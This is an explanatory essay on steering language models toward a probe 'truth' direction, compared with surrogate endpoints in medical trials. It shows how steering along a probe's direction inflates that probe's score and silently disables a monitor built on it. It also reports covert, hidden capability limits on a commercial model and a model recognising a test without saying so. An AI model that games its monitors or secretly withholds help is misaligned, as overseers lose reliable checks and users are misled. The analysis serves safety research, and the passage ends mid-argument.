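# Risks of steering language models toward a probed "truth" direction: lessons from surrogate endpoints in medicine

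## What does it mean to steer a model toward a probe direction?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes while producing each word, without changing its trained weights. Since at least 2023, researchers have tried using it to reduce false answers. They use a probe, a small classifier that scores each set of internal numbers, to find a pattern that goes with true statements, then push the model toward that pattern as it writes. In doing so, they assume that whatever raises the probe's score also makes the answers truer. Doctors who run drug trials make the same kind of assumption when they track a blood test instead of survival, and some patients have been harmed as a result.

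### Activations, probes and AUROC

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that is common in this research, has 32 layers. At each layer, the model computes an activation, a vector of several thousand numbers, for every token. Most work on steering uses activations from the residual stream, a running sum that every layer takes as input and adds to, so a change at one layer reaches all the later ones.

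The sentence "The city of Bishkek is in Kyrgyzstan" is true, and "The city of Bishkek is in Germany" is false. Both are adapted from training data that Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used for their probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. We can run each sentence through the model and record the activation at its last token. For simplicity, suppose each activation has only two numbers, (3, 2) for the true sentence and (1, 1) for the false one.

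A linear probe scores an activation h by multiplying its entries by the matching entries of a fixed vector w and adding the results. This score is the dot product w·h, and w is the probe direction. With w = (1, −0.5), the true sentence scores 3 − 1 = 2 and the false one scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. To find w, a researcher collects hundreds or thousands of labelled sentences and runs a fitting procedure, often logistic regression, that adjusts w until true sentences tend to score above false ones.

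A cruder method gets a vector from the same data without any fitting. It averages the activations of the true sentences and subtracts the average for the false ones. For the Bishkek pair, this mean difference is (3, 2) − (1, 1) = (2, 1). Bajwa and Poesio point out that with matched pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the two sentences share. The Bishkek sentences differ only in the country they name, so that pair alone yields a vector that mixes truth with the contrast between Kyrgyzstan and Germany. Averaging over many pairs should remove the effect of the countries.

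The mean difference and the best probe direction usually point in different directions. Activations for true sentences vary a good deal, and a probe does better if it avoids the directions in which that irrelevant variation is large. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, correct for this variation with the textbook formula w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ, where w is the probe direction, Δμ is the mean difference, and Σ is the covariance of activations within each class. Researchers have called both vectors a "truth direction", meaning one that separates activations for true statements from those for false ones. Some authors prefer "knowledge direction" or "factuality direction".

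Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random positive example (here a true sentence) scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose we add two more true sentences to the example, scoring 5 and 4, and two more false ones, scoring 3 and 0. The true sentence scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs. The exception is the pair in which the Kyrgyzstan sentence scores 2 and the false sentence scores 3. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, about 0.89. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC to accuracy because it depends only on the order of the scores, while accuracy depends on the chosen cutoff between "true" and "false".

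### Why anyone wants a truth direction

Steering toward a probe direction is attractive because a model may hold information that its answers do not show. For example, a model may be sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or pleases the user at the expense of accuracy. In Bajwa and Poesio's data, a user claims to be a geography professor, states a belief that Bishkek is in Germany, and asks the assistant where it believes the city is. A sycophantic assistant would answer Germany. If the model's activations still mark that answer as false, a probe could detect the error without anyone looking up Bishkek, and steering along the probe direction might prevent it.

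Decent evidence supports the general idea. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which probes recovered a concept from models that could not put it into words accurately. The team, at the interpretability company Goodfire, trained probes on the activations of Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, to detect made-up claims and grade corrections. They then rewarded the model for corrections that the probes scored highly. When run alongside the probes, the resulting model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer errors unprompted. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote, and the last 13 came from the corrections themselves.

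*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool that translates activations into English. When Anthropic's researchers applied it to Claude Opus 4.6 before release, they found signs that the model represented a situation as a test, even though its output never mentioned one. This finding is about the model's own situation rather than facts about the world, so it supports the idea of a truth direction only indirectly.

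For factual questions, the word "hold" needs some care. Sadeghi and Becker asked three open models 4,000 questions each. For each question, they generated one answer by choosing the most likely token at each step and five more by random sampling. In one class of errors, the first answer was wrong and at least one of the other five was right. They label these errors as cases where the sampling procedure could produce a correct answer, and don't make the stronger claim that the model knew it.

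### Steering, in research and in products

Steering adds a vector to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + a·u

Here u is the steering vector and a is a number that sets the strength. The vector can be the probe direction w, the mean difference, or another vector. Bajwa and Poesio scale each of their vectors so that a = 1 moves the average activation without a behaviour exactly to the average activation with it, and they try strengths from −2 to 2. In the Bishkek example, a = 1 moves the false sentence from (1, 1) to (3, 2), the position of the true sentence. Sadeghi and Becker make the size of the push proportional to the activation's length. Inference-Time Intervention, an early truthfulness method from 2023, added its vectors inside selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

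Work on steering toward truth has mostly used open models of modest size. Sadeghi and Becker use three models with between 8 and 12 billion parameters, and Bajwa and Poesio, who steer for deception and sycophancy, use one with 8 billion. The large developers describe a different use of probes in their products. Google, for example, uses them as detectors. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings shaped probes now running in the public versions of Gemini to catch misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes add little computation because they read activations that the model has already computed. A score above a threshold can trigger a safeguard, but the probes do not change the activations.

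Anthropic came closer to steering in a product, though its purpose was to limit the model's help rather than improve its answers. In June 2026, the company announced limits on requests for help with building frontier language models, which would be hidden from users. The announcement was in the system card for Claude Fable 5, the document that describes the model's tests and safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage, which listed steering vectors as one possible method, along with altered prompts and a light form of retraining, but did not specify which was in use. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company backed down almost immediately after researchers and developers objected, some of them calling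 the limits secret sabotage.

The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, describes a simpler scheme, in which a classifier detects such requests and a less capable model answers them. It says that early prototypes of the first scheme, which modified the model's capabilities as it ran, caused repeated reasoning failures. It also reports using steering as an experimental technique, in which Anthropic steered Mythos 5 away from awareness of being graded to see how its behaviour changed. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 described that model's cybersecurity safeguards as blocking classifiers.

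None of this is steering a product toward truth. Some company could still be doing so quietly, because users cannot see changes to activations from outside. In June, users learned of this possibility from a passage in a 319-page document.

### Steering moves its own probe

Put the steering rule into the probe score and one line of algebra follows:

w·h′ = w·(h + a·u) = w·h + a·(w·u)

Steering raises the score by a·(w·u), which depends only on the strength a, the probe w and the steering vector u. The increase is therefore the same whatever the prompt and answer are, and whether or not they are true. In the example, w·u = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. With the text unchanged, steering at a = 1 raises the score of the sentence that puts Bishkek in Germany from 0.5 to 2, which equals the true sentence's unsteered score. At a = 2, the false sentence's activation becomes (5, 3) and its score rises to 3.5, well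 above the true sentence's unsteered score.

In the usual cases, w·u is positive, so steering along u raises the probe score. If the researcher steers along the probe direction itself, then u = w, and w·w is positive because it is a sum of squares. If u is the mean difference, w·u equals the average score of the true sentences minus the average score of the false ones, which is positive for any useful probe. The researcher can calculate the size of the rise before running the experiment, so a higher probe score after steering is not evidence that the model has become more truthful.

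AUROC doesn't help either, because steering every example with the same vector and strength adds the same amount to every score and leaves their order unchanged. The six sentences above therefore keep their AUROC of 8/9. Steering along a probe's direction can also disable a safety monitor that uses the same probe with a fixed threshold. Suppose the monitor flags as false any sentence that scores below 1. Before steering, it catches two of the three false sentences, which score 0.5 and 0. Steering at a = 2 adds 3 to every score, which raises those two to 3.5 and 3, so the monitor flags nothing.

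The algebra is exact only at the layer and token where the push is added. A probe at a later layer measures both the push, which remains in the running sum, and the response of the layers in between. That response is informative, but the probe score doesn't separate it from the push. A cleaner method is to run the finished answer through an unsteered copy of the model and probe that copy. Prasad and colleagues do something similar in training by applying their reward probes to the activations of the original model instead of the model being trained. In both cases, the score can change only if the text changes, but a text might still get a better probe score without becoming more accurate.

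The score rises linearly as a increases, but the answers are not guaranteed to follow it. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model for four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt built the vector to do this, so the result doesn't prove that ordinary truth vectors behave the same way, but it shows that steering further in one direction need not produce more of the same thing. In a less contrived test, Bajwa and Poesio measured steering by its effect on how the model perceived a text and by its effect on what the model wrote, and found that the two measures can disagree outright.

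### The medical parallel

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, often a biomarker such as blood pressure or cholesterol, that a trial uses in place of the true outcome. The true outcome is what patients care about, usually survival or health. In steering, the true outcome is correct and useful answers, and the probe score is the surrogate.

| Medicine | Steering |
|---|---|
| Patient | Prompt |
| Drug | Steering |
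| Biomarker (surrogate endpoint) | Probe score |
| Health (true outcome) | Correct answers |

The steering strength a corresponds to the dose. Both fields use a stand-in for much the same reason. Cholesterol responds in weeks, while heart attacks take years to accumulate. Checking a model's claims one by one is also slow, and it is expensive compared with a probe, which costs very little to run. Prasad and colleagues estimate that their probe rewards cost roughly a ninetieth as much as the grader that supplied their labels, a large model with web search.

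A change in a probe's reading after steering is weaker evidence than a change in a biomarker after treatment, because steering sets the reading directly. A pill that lowers blood pressure does so by acting on the vessels or the kidneys, which may also affect the risk of a stroke, so the lower reading is at least weak evidence about the disease. Steering is closer to injecting patients with the substance that a blood test measures. The test result would then show only that the injection went in. The injection might also help or harm the patients, just as steering changes what the model writes, but only the patients' health could show which. Even among ordinary drugs, which act on the biomarker through biology, some have improved the reading and harmed the people who took them.

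## How have treatments improved a biomarker and still harmed patients?

By early 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide, two drugs that suppress the irregular heartbeats seen on a heart monitor. That April, the safety board of a large trial found that the drugs had more than doubled the death rate among heart attack survivors.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

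A heart attack scars the heart muscle and can disturb the electrical signals that time each beat. Many survivors have extra beats, in which a lower chamber contracts before it has filled. These often cause no symptoms, but survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) notes that their risk was higher regardless of how well the heart pumped.

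Biology seemed to explain the link. Extra beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, electrical chaos that soon kills unless a shock restores the heart's rhythm (Leefmann, 2021, *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*). If extra beats set off the fatal rhythm, a drug that removed them should save lives.

Leefmann, drawing on Bennett Holman's history of the case, reports that Bernard Lown, a cardiologist who promoted the link between extra beats and sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed the beats suppressed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the drug companies held a conference to decide whether new drugs should have to prevent deaths or only suppress extra beats. By Holman's account, the organisers favoured speakers friendly to industry, and the chair, who had company support, headed off critical discussion. The FDA accepted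 suppression as the endpoint, although several of its people acknowledged that it did not guarantee a benefit to patients. Flecainide reached the market in 1986 and encainide in 1987.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute then sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. From June 1987, 27 centres recruited people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. They had to average at least six extra beats an hour on a monitor, with mild symptoms or none. They also needed a weakened heart. Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I* gives the cutoff as an ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the main chamber pumps out with each beat) below 55%, or below 40% if more than 90 days had passed since the heart attack.

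Before randomising anyone, doctors tried up to three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) on each patient and checked the effect with a portable monitor. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase, and the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). Only these responders went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. The surrogate had therefore improved in every randomised patient, so a failure to suppress the extra beats could not explain a bad result.

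The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months of follow-up. Of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%), a relative risk of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The drugs were meant to prevent nonfatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, but these together numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo, a relative risk of 3.6.

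The final analysis, which Journal Watch (1991) summarised, added a few patients and deaths. The deaths break down as follows:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Nonfatal problems, including fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and bouts of fast heart rhythm, were about as common on placebo as on the drugs. A doctor who watched both the monitor and the usual side effects would have had no reason to stop the treatment.

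The investigators could not say why the patients died. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* (Lane and Tinker, 2017) describes one plausible mechanism. Both drugs block the sodium channels that carry the heart's electrical signal, which slows the signal. A slowed signal can circle back into tissue that has already recovered from the last beat and set it off again, producing a self-sustaining fast rhythm. If this is right, the same action that reduced the abnormal beats on the monitor also killed patients.

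Moricizine had not shown the same excess of deaths, so the investigators kept testing it in a second trial, CAST-II. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010), doctors raised the dose to try to suppress 80% of the extra beats, or 90% of the short runs of fast beats. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 on placebo or no treatment. The investigators stopped that trial early too.

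After the 1989 results, the FDA and the manufacturers urged doctors to reserve encainide and flecainide for immediately life-threatening arrhythmias. *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997) reports that sales of drugs in their class fell by 75%. Encainide and moricizine later left the market, and doctors now avoid flecainide in patients with damaged hearts.

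The number of people the drugs killed outside the trial is disputed. Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine* compared the toll to that of a war. Anderson and colleagues checked the claim against national death rates from coronary disease, which fell steadily from 1982 to 1991, including the years when the drugs were popular. They could rule out an excess of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year, but a smaller excess could easily go unnoticed while death rates were falling. The harm became clear only when patients taking the drugs were compared with a placebo group.

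### Torcetrapib and good cholesterol

Cholesterol travels through the blood in particles called lipoproteins. People with high levels of low-density lipoprotein (LDL) have more heart attacks, and people with high levels of high-density lipoprotein (HDL) have fewer, so HDL became known as good cholesterol. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL. Pfizer developed torcetrapib to block CETP, which should raise HDL and lower LDL.

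The company tested torcetrapib in the ILLUMINATE trial, with 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. All of them took atorvastatin, a standard drug that lowers LDL, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year on torcetrapib, HDL had risen by 72.1% and LDL had fallen by 24.9% (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007, *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*).

The investigators had planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years. In December 2006, after a median of 550 days, they stopped the trial on the safety board's advice because too many patients on torcetrapib were dying. A month earlier, the board had told Pfizer there was no reason to stop, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007).

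Major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, occurred in 6.2% of patients on torcetrapib and 5.0% of those not taking it. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of events over time, was 1.25 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). For death from any cause, it was 1.58 (1.14 to 2.19). The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) reports 49 deaths from cardiovascular disease with torcetrapib and 35 without it, and 40 deaths from other causes with the drug and 20 without it. These numbers are small, but we would not expect a cholesterol drug that was only ineffective to double deaths from other causes.

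Patients who took torcetrapib also had higher levels of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys keep salt and lose potassium. Their systolic blood pressure rose by 5.4 mm Hg, compared with 0.9 in the other group. *The Off-Target Effects of Torcetrapib* (Funder, 2009) describes laboratory work in which the drug made human adrenal tumour cells release aldosterone about as strongly as angiotensin II, a natural hormone that triggers its release. Experiments with other CETP blockers showed that a molecule does not need to block CETP to have this effect. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure in rats, which have no CETP.

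It is less certain that aldosterone caused the deaths. Patients on torcetrapib whose potassium fell more were more likely to die, as would be expected if aldosterone were responsible. But those whose systolic pressure rose by more than 2.5 mm Hg died less often than the rest (0.9% against 1.5%), so the rise in blood pressure is a poor explanation on its own. Both comparisons were post hoc, and the patients compared may have differed in other ways. Barter and colleagues called the mechanism unknown and did not rule out harm from blocking CETP itself.

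Results from later drugs, reviewed in *Roles of peripheral lipoproteins and cholesteryl ester transfer protein*, make it look unlikely that blocking CETP causes harm, and they also weaken the case that raising HDL helps patients. Dalcetrapib raised HDL by about 30% with little effect on LDL or blood pressure, and its developers stopped the trials because it did so little for patients. Anacetrapib lowered LDL as well as raising HDL, and it reduced major coronary events over 6.4 years. Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein (2021), in *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, report that inherited variants that change HDL alone show no link with heart disease. They conclude that the benefit of these drugs comes from lowering LDL and related particles. Their review comes partly from NewAmsterdam Pharma, which is developing its own CETP blocker, but the genetic studies and the dalcetrapib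 result support the same conclusion.

Some researchers doubt that side effects could account for torcetrapib's failure. *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that they would have had to cancel a 25% benefit from lower LDL and a 75% benefit from higher HDL before doing any net harm. But if HDL does not itself reduce risk, raising it gave no benefit to cancel. The 25% figure for LDL is probably too high as well. Nurmohamed and colleagues give a rule of thumb from other drugs that lowering LDL by 1 mmol/L cuts risk by about 22%. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by about 0.58 mmol/L relative to the comparison group, which predicts about 13% fewer events. Events instead rose by 25%, so the drug's other effects would have had to raise them by around 44%, which is large but conceivable.

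*Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* describes an imaging trial in which torcetrapib raised HDL by 52% and lowered LDL by 21% in people with inherited high cholesterol. After two years, ultrasound showed no overall difference in the thickness of their neck arteries, a measure closer to the disease than blood cholesterol. In one segment, the common carotid, the walls had thickened more in patients taking the drug.

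### Rosiglitazone, fluoride and venetoclax

Regulators in the United States and Europe approved rosiglitazone for type 2 diabetes in 1999 and 2000, after short trials showed that it lowered blood glucose and HbA1c, a blood marker of average glucose over the previous few months. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) recounts that, about ten years after approval, pooled trials and a six-year trial of 4,447 patients showed no cardiovascular benefit. More patients on the drug were hospitalized with heart failure, and there were signs of extra heart attacks. In 2010, European regulators took it off the market and the FDA restricted its use. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013, after a re-examination of the long trial did not confirm the extra heart attacks, but the drug did increase heart failure.

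Fluoride builds bone, and denser bones usually break less often. In a four-year trial published in 1990, Riggs and colleagues gave fluoride or a placebo to 202 women with osteoporosis. Fluoride raised the density of the lower spine by 35% relative to placebo but did not reduce spinal fractures. Women on fluoride had 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24 among women on placebo. Fluoride probably makes new bone more brittle by changing its structure, which a density scan doesn't detect because it measures only the amount of mineral.

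In cancer trials, the usual surrogate is the time until the disease progresses. The BELLINI trial, published in 2020, added venetoclax or a placebo to standard drugs for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Venetoclax roughly doubled the median time to progression or death, from 11.5 months to 22.4. But by the time of an early analysis, 41 of 194 patients on venetoclax had died (21%), against 11 of 97 on placebo (11%). Several of the extra deaths were from infections. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) describes trials of diethylstilbestrol, an older hormone treatment for prostate cancer. High doses shrank tumours and delayed progression, but the drug almost certainly damaged the heart, and patients on a low dose or a placebo lived longer.

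A surrogate can also fail without harming patients. Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is another particle that carries cholesterol, and genetic studies have long suggested that it causes heart disease. In November 2026, researchers presented a seven-year trial of pelacarsen, the first drug aimed at Lp(a) to reach a large outcome trial. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that the drug cut Lp(a) by 78% but did not change the time to a heart attack, a stroke or the other events the researchers counted. *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (Campbell, 2026) puts the number of patients at 8,323, so the trial would probably have detected a large benefit.

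### When a tighter target does harm

High blood glucose damages blood vessels, and treating it helps people with diabetes. The ACCORD trial, which reported in 2008, tested whether lowering it almost to normal would help more, using HbA1c as the biomarker of average blood glucose. The trial assigned 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes to an HbA1c target of either below 6.0% (intensive treatment) or 7.0% to 7.9% (standard treatment). The intensive group reached a median of 6.4%, compared with 7.5% in the standard group. After three and a half years, 257 patients in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group (hazard ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). Intensive treatment did reduce nonfatal heart attacks, so it would have looked beneficial if the trial had counted only those.

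The CHOIR trial (2006) tested epoetin, a drug that raises haemoglobin, in 1,432 patients with chronic kidney disease and anaemia. Haemoglobin carries oxygen in the blood, and patients with more of it tend to do better. Doctors aimed for a haemoglobin level of 13.5 grams per decilitre in one group and 11.3 in the other. In the higher-target group, 125 patients died or had a heart attack, a stroke or a hospital stay for heart failure, compared with 97 in the lower-target group (hazard ratio 1.34, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.74). The higher-target group didn't report a better quality of life.

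In both trials, treating patients more aggressively to improve a reading did harm, yet later analyses found that patients with better readings did better. Among the ACCORD patients assigned to intensive treatment, those with lower HbA1c were less likely to die. In CHOIR, patients who reached their haemoglobin target did better than those who missed it, and high doses of epoetin were associated with worse outcomes. Patients who respond easily to treatment are often healthier to begin with, while doctors keep raising the dose for those who don't respond.

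### Four causal explanations

In their 1996 paper *Surrogate end points in clinical trials*, the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described four ways a surrogate can mislead.

- **The surrogate is off the causal path.** The disease affects both the surrogate and the outcome, so the two move together in untreated patients. Changing the surrogate does nothing to the outcome.
- **The drug acts on only one of several paths.** The surrogate does help cause the outcome, but the disease also reaches the outcome by other routes, which the drug leaves open.
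- **The surrogate misses the path through which the drug works.** The drug changes the course of the disease in a way that the surrogate doesn't register.
- **The drug has effects of its own.** It acts on the body in ways that have nothing to do with the disease process.

Most of the trials above are newer than the paper, and several fit more than one explanation. The table lists the best match for each trial.

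| Treatment | Change in surrogate | Result for patients | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide, flecainide | Fewer extra beats | More deaths | Effects of its own |
| Torcetrapib | HDL up, LDL down | More deaths | Effects of its own |
| Dalcetrapib | HDL up | No benefit | Off the causal path |
| Pelacarsen | Lp(a) down | No benefit | One of several paths |
| Rosiglitazone | Glucose down | More heart failure | Effects of its own |
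| Fluoride | Bone density up | More fractures outside the spine | Surrogate misses the path |
| Venetoclax in myeloma | Slower progression | More deaths | Effects of its own |
| Intensive glucose control | HbA1c down | More deaths | Effects of its own |
| Epoetin, high target | Haemoglobin up | More deaths and cardiovascular events | Effects of its own |

Pelacarsen is hard to classify. If Lp(a) causes heart disease, as the genetic evidence suggests, other causes may have dominated in patients whose arteries were already diseased. If it doesn't, Lp(a) belongs with HDL, off the causal path. The last two rows are also uncertain, because nobody has established what killed the extra patients in ACCORD, and the high doses in CHOIR are only a suspected cause of harm.

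A treatment that improves a surrogate leaves patients worse off than a placebo would only if it also affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Fluoride did this by reducing the quality of bone, and torcetrapib probably did it through aldosterone. If the surrogate is just off the causal path, the drug doesn't help, and if the drug blocks only one of several causal paths, it helps less than expected. Studying the surrogates more closely would not have revealed the harmful routes, so researchers had to count fractures and deaths.

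A treatment can also help patients through effects the biomarker doesn't capture. Ellenberg cites a trial of interferon gamma in chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder. The drug was highly effective at preventing serious infections, but the laboratory markers that were supposed to explain its benefit did not change. Beta-blockers, another group of heart drugs, improved survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing extra beats. A doctor who chose drugs by how well they suppressed extra beats might have preferred flecainide to beta-blockers.

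All four explanations have a counterpart in steering. A probe direction might correlate with true statements without helping the model produce them. Steering might correct one source of false answers, such as deference to the user, and leave the others in place. It might change the answers through a mechanism that the probe doesn't measure. Or the added vector might disrupt something unrelated to truth, such as the model's ability to follow instructions. Only the last two could make the answers worse, and the probe score would not reveal either.

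### Surrogates that held up

Blood pressure has served as a surrogate for decades. Moderately high blood pressure causes no discomfort, so lowering it has no immediate benefit for the patient. But as Ellenberg explains, large trials have amply shown that drugs which lower blood pressure also prevent heart attacks and strokes. Makers of a new blood pressure drug therefore only need to show that it lowers blood pressure.

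Blood pressure worked as a surrogate for stroke partly because high pressure strains artery walls directly, so it lies on the causal path to a stroke. The trials also covered drugs that lower pressure in different ways, some by removing salt and water and others by slowing the heart or relaxing the vessels. Because these drugs have different side effects, the lower pressure is the most natural explanation for the benefit they share. If all the evidence had come from one type of drug, another effect of that drug might have been responsible. Ellenberg warns that a surrogate that suits one class of treatments may not suit another that works differently.

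LDL has passed a similar test. Statins, two other types of drug and several inherited variants all lower it by different mechanisms, and Nurmohamed and colleagues report that each unit of LDL removed reduces risk by about the same amount regardless of mechanism. But even a surrogate this well supported doesn't measure a new drug's other effects. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by a quarter, and more patients died with it than without it.

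In the early 1990s, doctors monitored HIV patients by counting their CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, because a low count predicted illness and death. A large trial of zidovudine in people without symptoms showed that the drug changed the count but not the rate of progression or death. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* (Ayupova, Solovyeva et al., 2025) describes the measure that later proved reliable, the amount of virus in the blood. This measure is closer to the cause of the disease than the CD4 count is.

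### How much do surrogate trials overstate the benefit?

Disasters like encainide can't show how far a typical surrogate misleads. In 2013, a team led by Oriana Ciani compared 84 trials whose main outcome was a surrogate with 101 whose main outcome mattered to patients directly. On average, treatment cut the odds of a bad result by roughly half in the surrogate trials (odds ratio 0.51) and by about a quarter in the others (0.76). After the team adjusted for differences between the trials, the benefit looked 46% larger with a surrogate (ratio of odds ratios 1.46).

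The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.05 to 2.04, so the true exaggeration could be anywhere from 5% to 104%. The two sets of trials also tested different treatments in different patients, and the adjustment may not have removed every difference. Drugs usually affect a biomarker before they affect survival, so we should expect some gap even when the surrogate is sound. The gap becomes a problem when a doctor or regulator takes the larger number as the benefit to patients.

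Trials often use a surrogate as their main outcome. Ciani and colleagues cite a review of 626 randomised trials published in 2005 and 2006, of which 107 did so. Only a third of the reports on those 107 trials discussed whether anyone had validated the surrogate.

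## What must be shown before a biomarker can stand in for the outcome?

A biomarker that predicts which patients will die may not show whether a drug will save them. Frequent extra heartbeats predicted death, yet two drugs that suppressed them raised the death rate. Since the late 1980s, statisticians have therefore worked on a stricter requirement, that a treatment's effect on the biomarker should reveal its effect on the outcome.

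### Prentice's definition

Researchers used to justify a surrogate mainly by its correlation with the true outcome, often with a biological argument for the link. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Prentice (1989) required more than correlation, defining a surrogate as a measurement for which a test of whether treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. This definition concerns only whether an effect exists, not its size.

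To turn this into something a researcher can check, let Z be the treatment (1 for the drug, 0 for the placebo), S the surrogate and T the true outcome. The central condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Given a patient's surrogate reading, knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve our prediction of the outcome. The surrogate S must also predict the outcome T, that is, P(T | S) ≠ P(T). Finally, the treatment's effects on the surrogate must not cancel out, as they would if a drug moved some patients to safer readings and others to more dangerous ones, leaving the average risk unchanged. Prentice stated these conditions in terms of death rates over time, with S as the full history of readings up to a given moment.

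Prentice's main example was mammography. Screening trials take many years, so researchers wanted to count diagnoses of advanced breast cancer instead of deaths. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 30% of women with an advanced diagnosis die of the disease and 1% of other women do, with or without screening. If screening lowers the share of women with advanced cancer from 4% to 3%, the death rate falls from 2.16% to 1.87%:

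0.04 × 30% + 0.96 × 1% = 2.16%

0.03 × 30% + 0.97 × 1% = 1.87%

If screening leaves the share of advanced cancers at 4%, the death rate stays at 2.16%. Screening cannot change the death rate without changing that share, so testing whether screening changes the share is a valid way to test whether it changes the death rate.

Real cancers rarely fit the assumption that screening doesn't change the 30% and the 1%. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women outside it have almost no risk of dying, but narrow enough that women inside it die at the same rate with or without screening. A broad category would include both small and large tumours, and screening would shift women toward the small ones, which are less deadly.

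Prentice found similar problems with tumour shrinkage as a surrogate for survival in cancer trials. The condition fails if one treatment has life-threatening side effects, because those kill patients without involving the tumour. It also fails if the surrogate counts only tumours that disappear completely and one drug shrinks the remaining tumours more than the other does.

A surrogate is therefore valid only for particular treatments. For example, smoking could serve as a surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of lessons that discourage smoking, but not in a trial of a pill that prevents cancer in people who smoke.

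### Why the condition is hard to establish

Later statisticians often restate Prentice's conditions as four criteria. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* (Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) lists them: the treatment must affect the surrogate, the treatment must affect the true outcome, the surrogate must affect the true outcome, and the treatment's whole effect on the outcome must run through the surrogate. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* contrasts this ideal with two other possibilities: only part of the effect runs through the surrogate, or the treatment affects the surrogate and survival independently.

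To check the fourth criterion, a researcher can fit a regression:

T = μ + β_S·Z + γ·S + error

Here μ is a constant, γ is the change in the outcome associated with a one-unit increase in the surrogate, and β_S is the treatment effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. If the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, β_S should be zero.

No trial can show that β_S is exactly zero. A small trial will often miss a remaining effect, so poor data can make a surrogate look good. The second criterion is awkward because a trial large enough to show an effect on deaths makes a surrogate unnecessary. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) add that the criteria match Prentice's definition exactly only when both endpoints have two possible values, such as dead or alive. In *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, Buyse (2011) credits Prentice with focusing attention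 on formal validation, but suspects that the definition also made people too pessimistic about finding any good surrogate.

A deeper problem arises when something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose a patient's biomarker reading equals their fitness, plus 1 if they take the drug, and their health score equals the reading plus twice their fitness. The drug improves health by 1, entirely through the biomarker, so the biomarker ought to pass.

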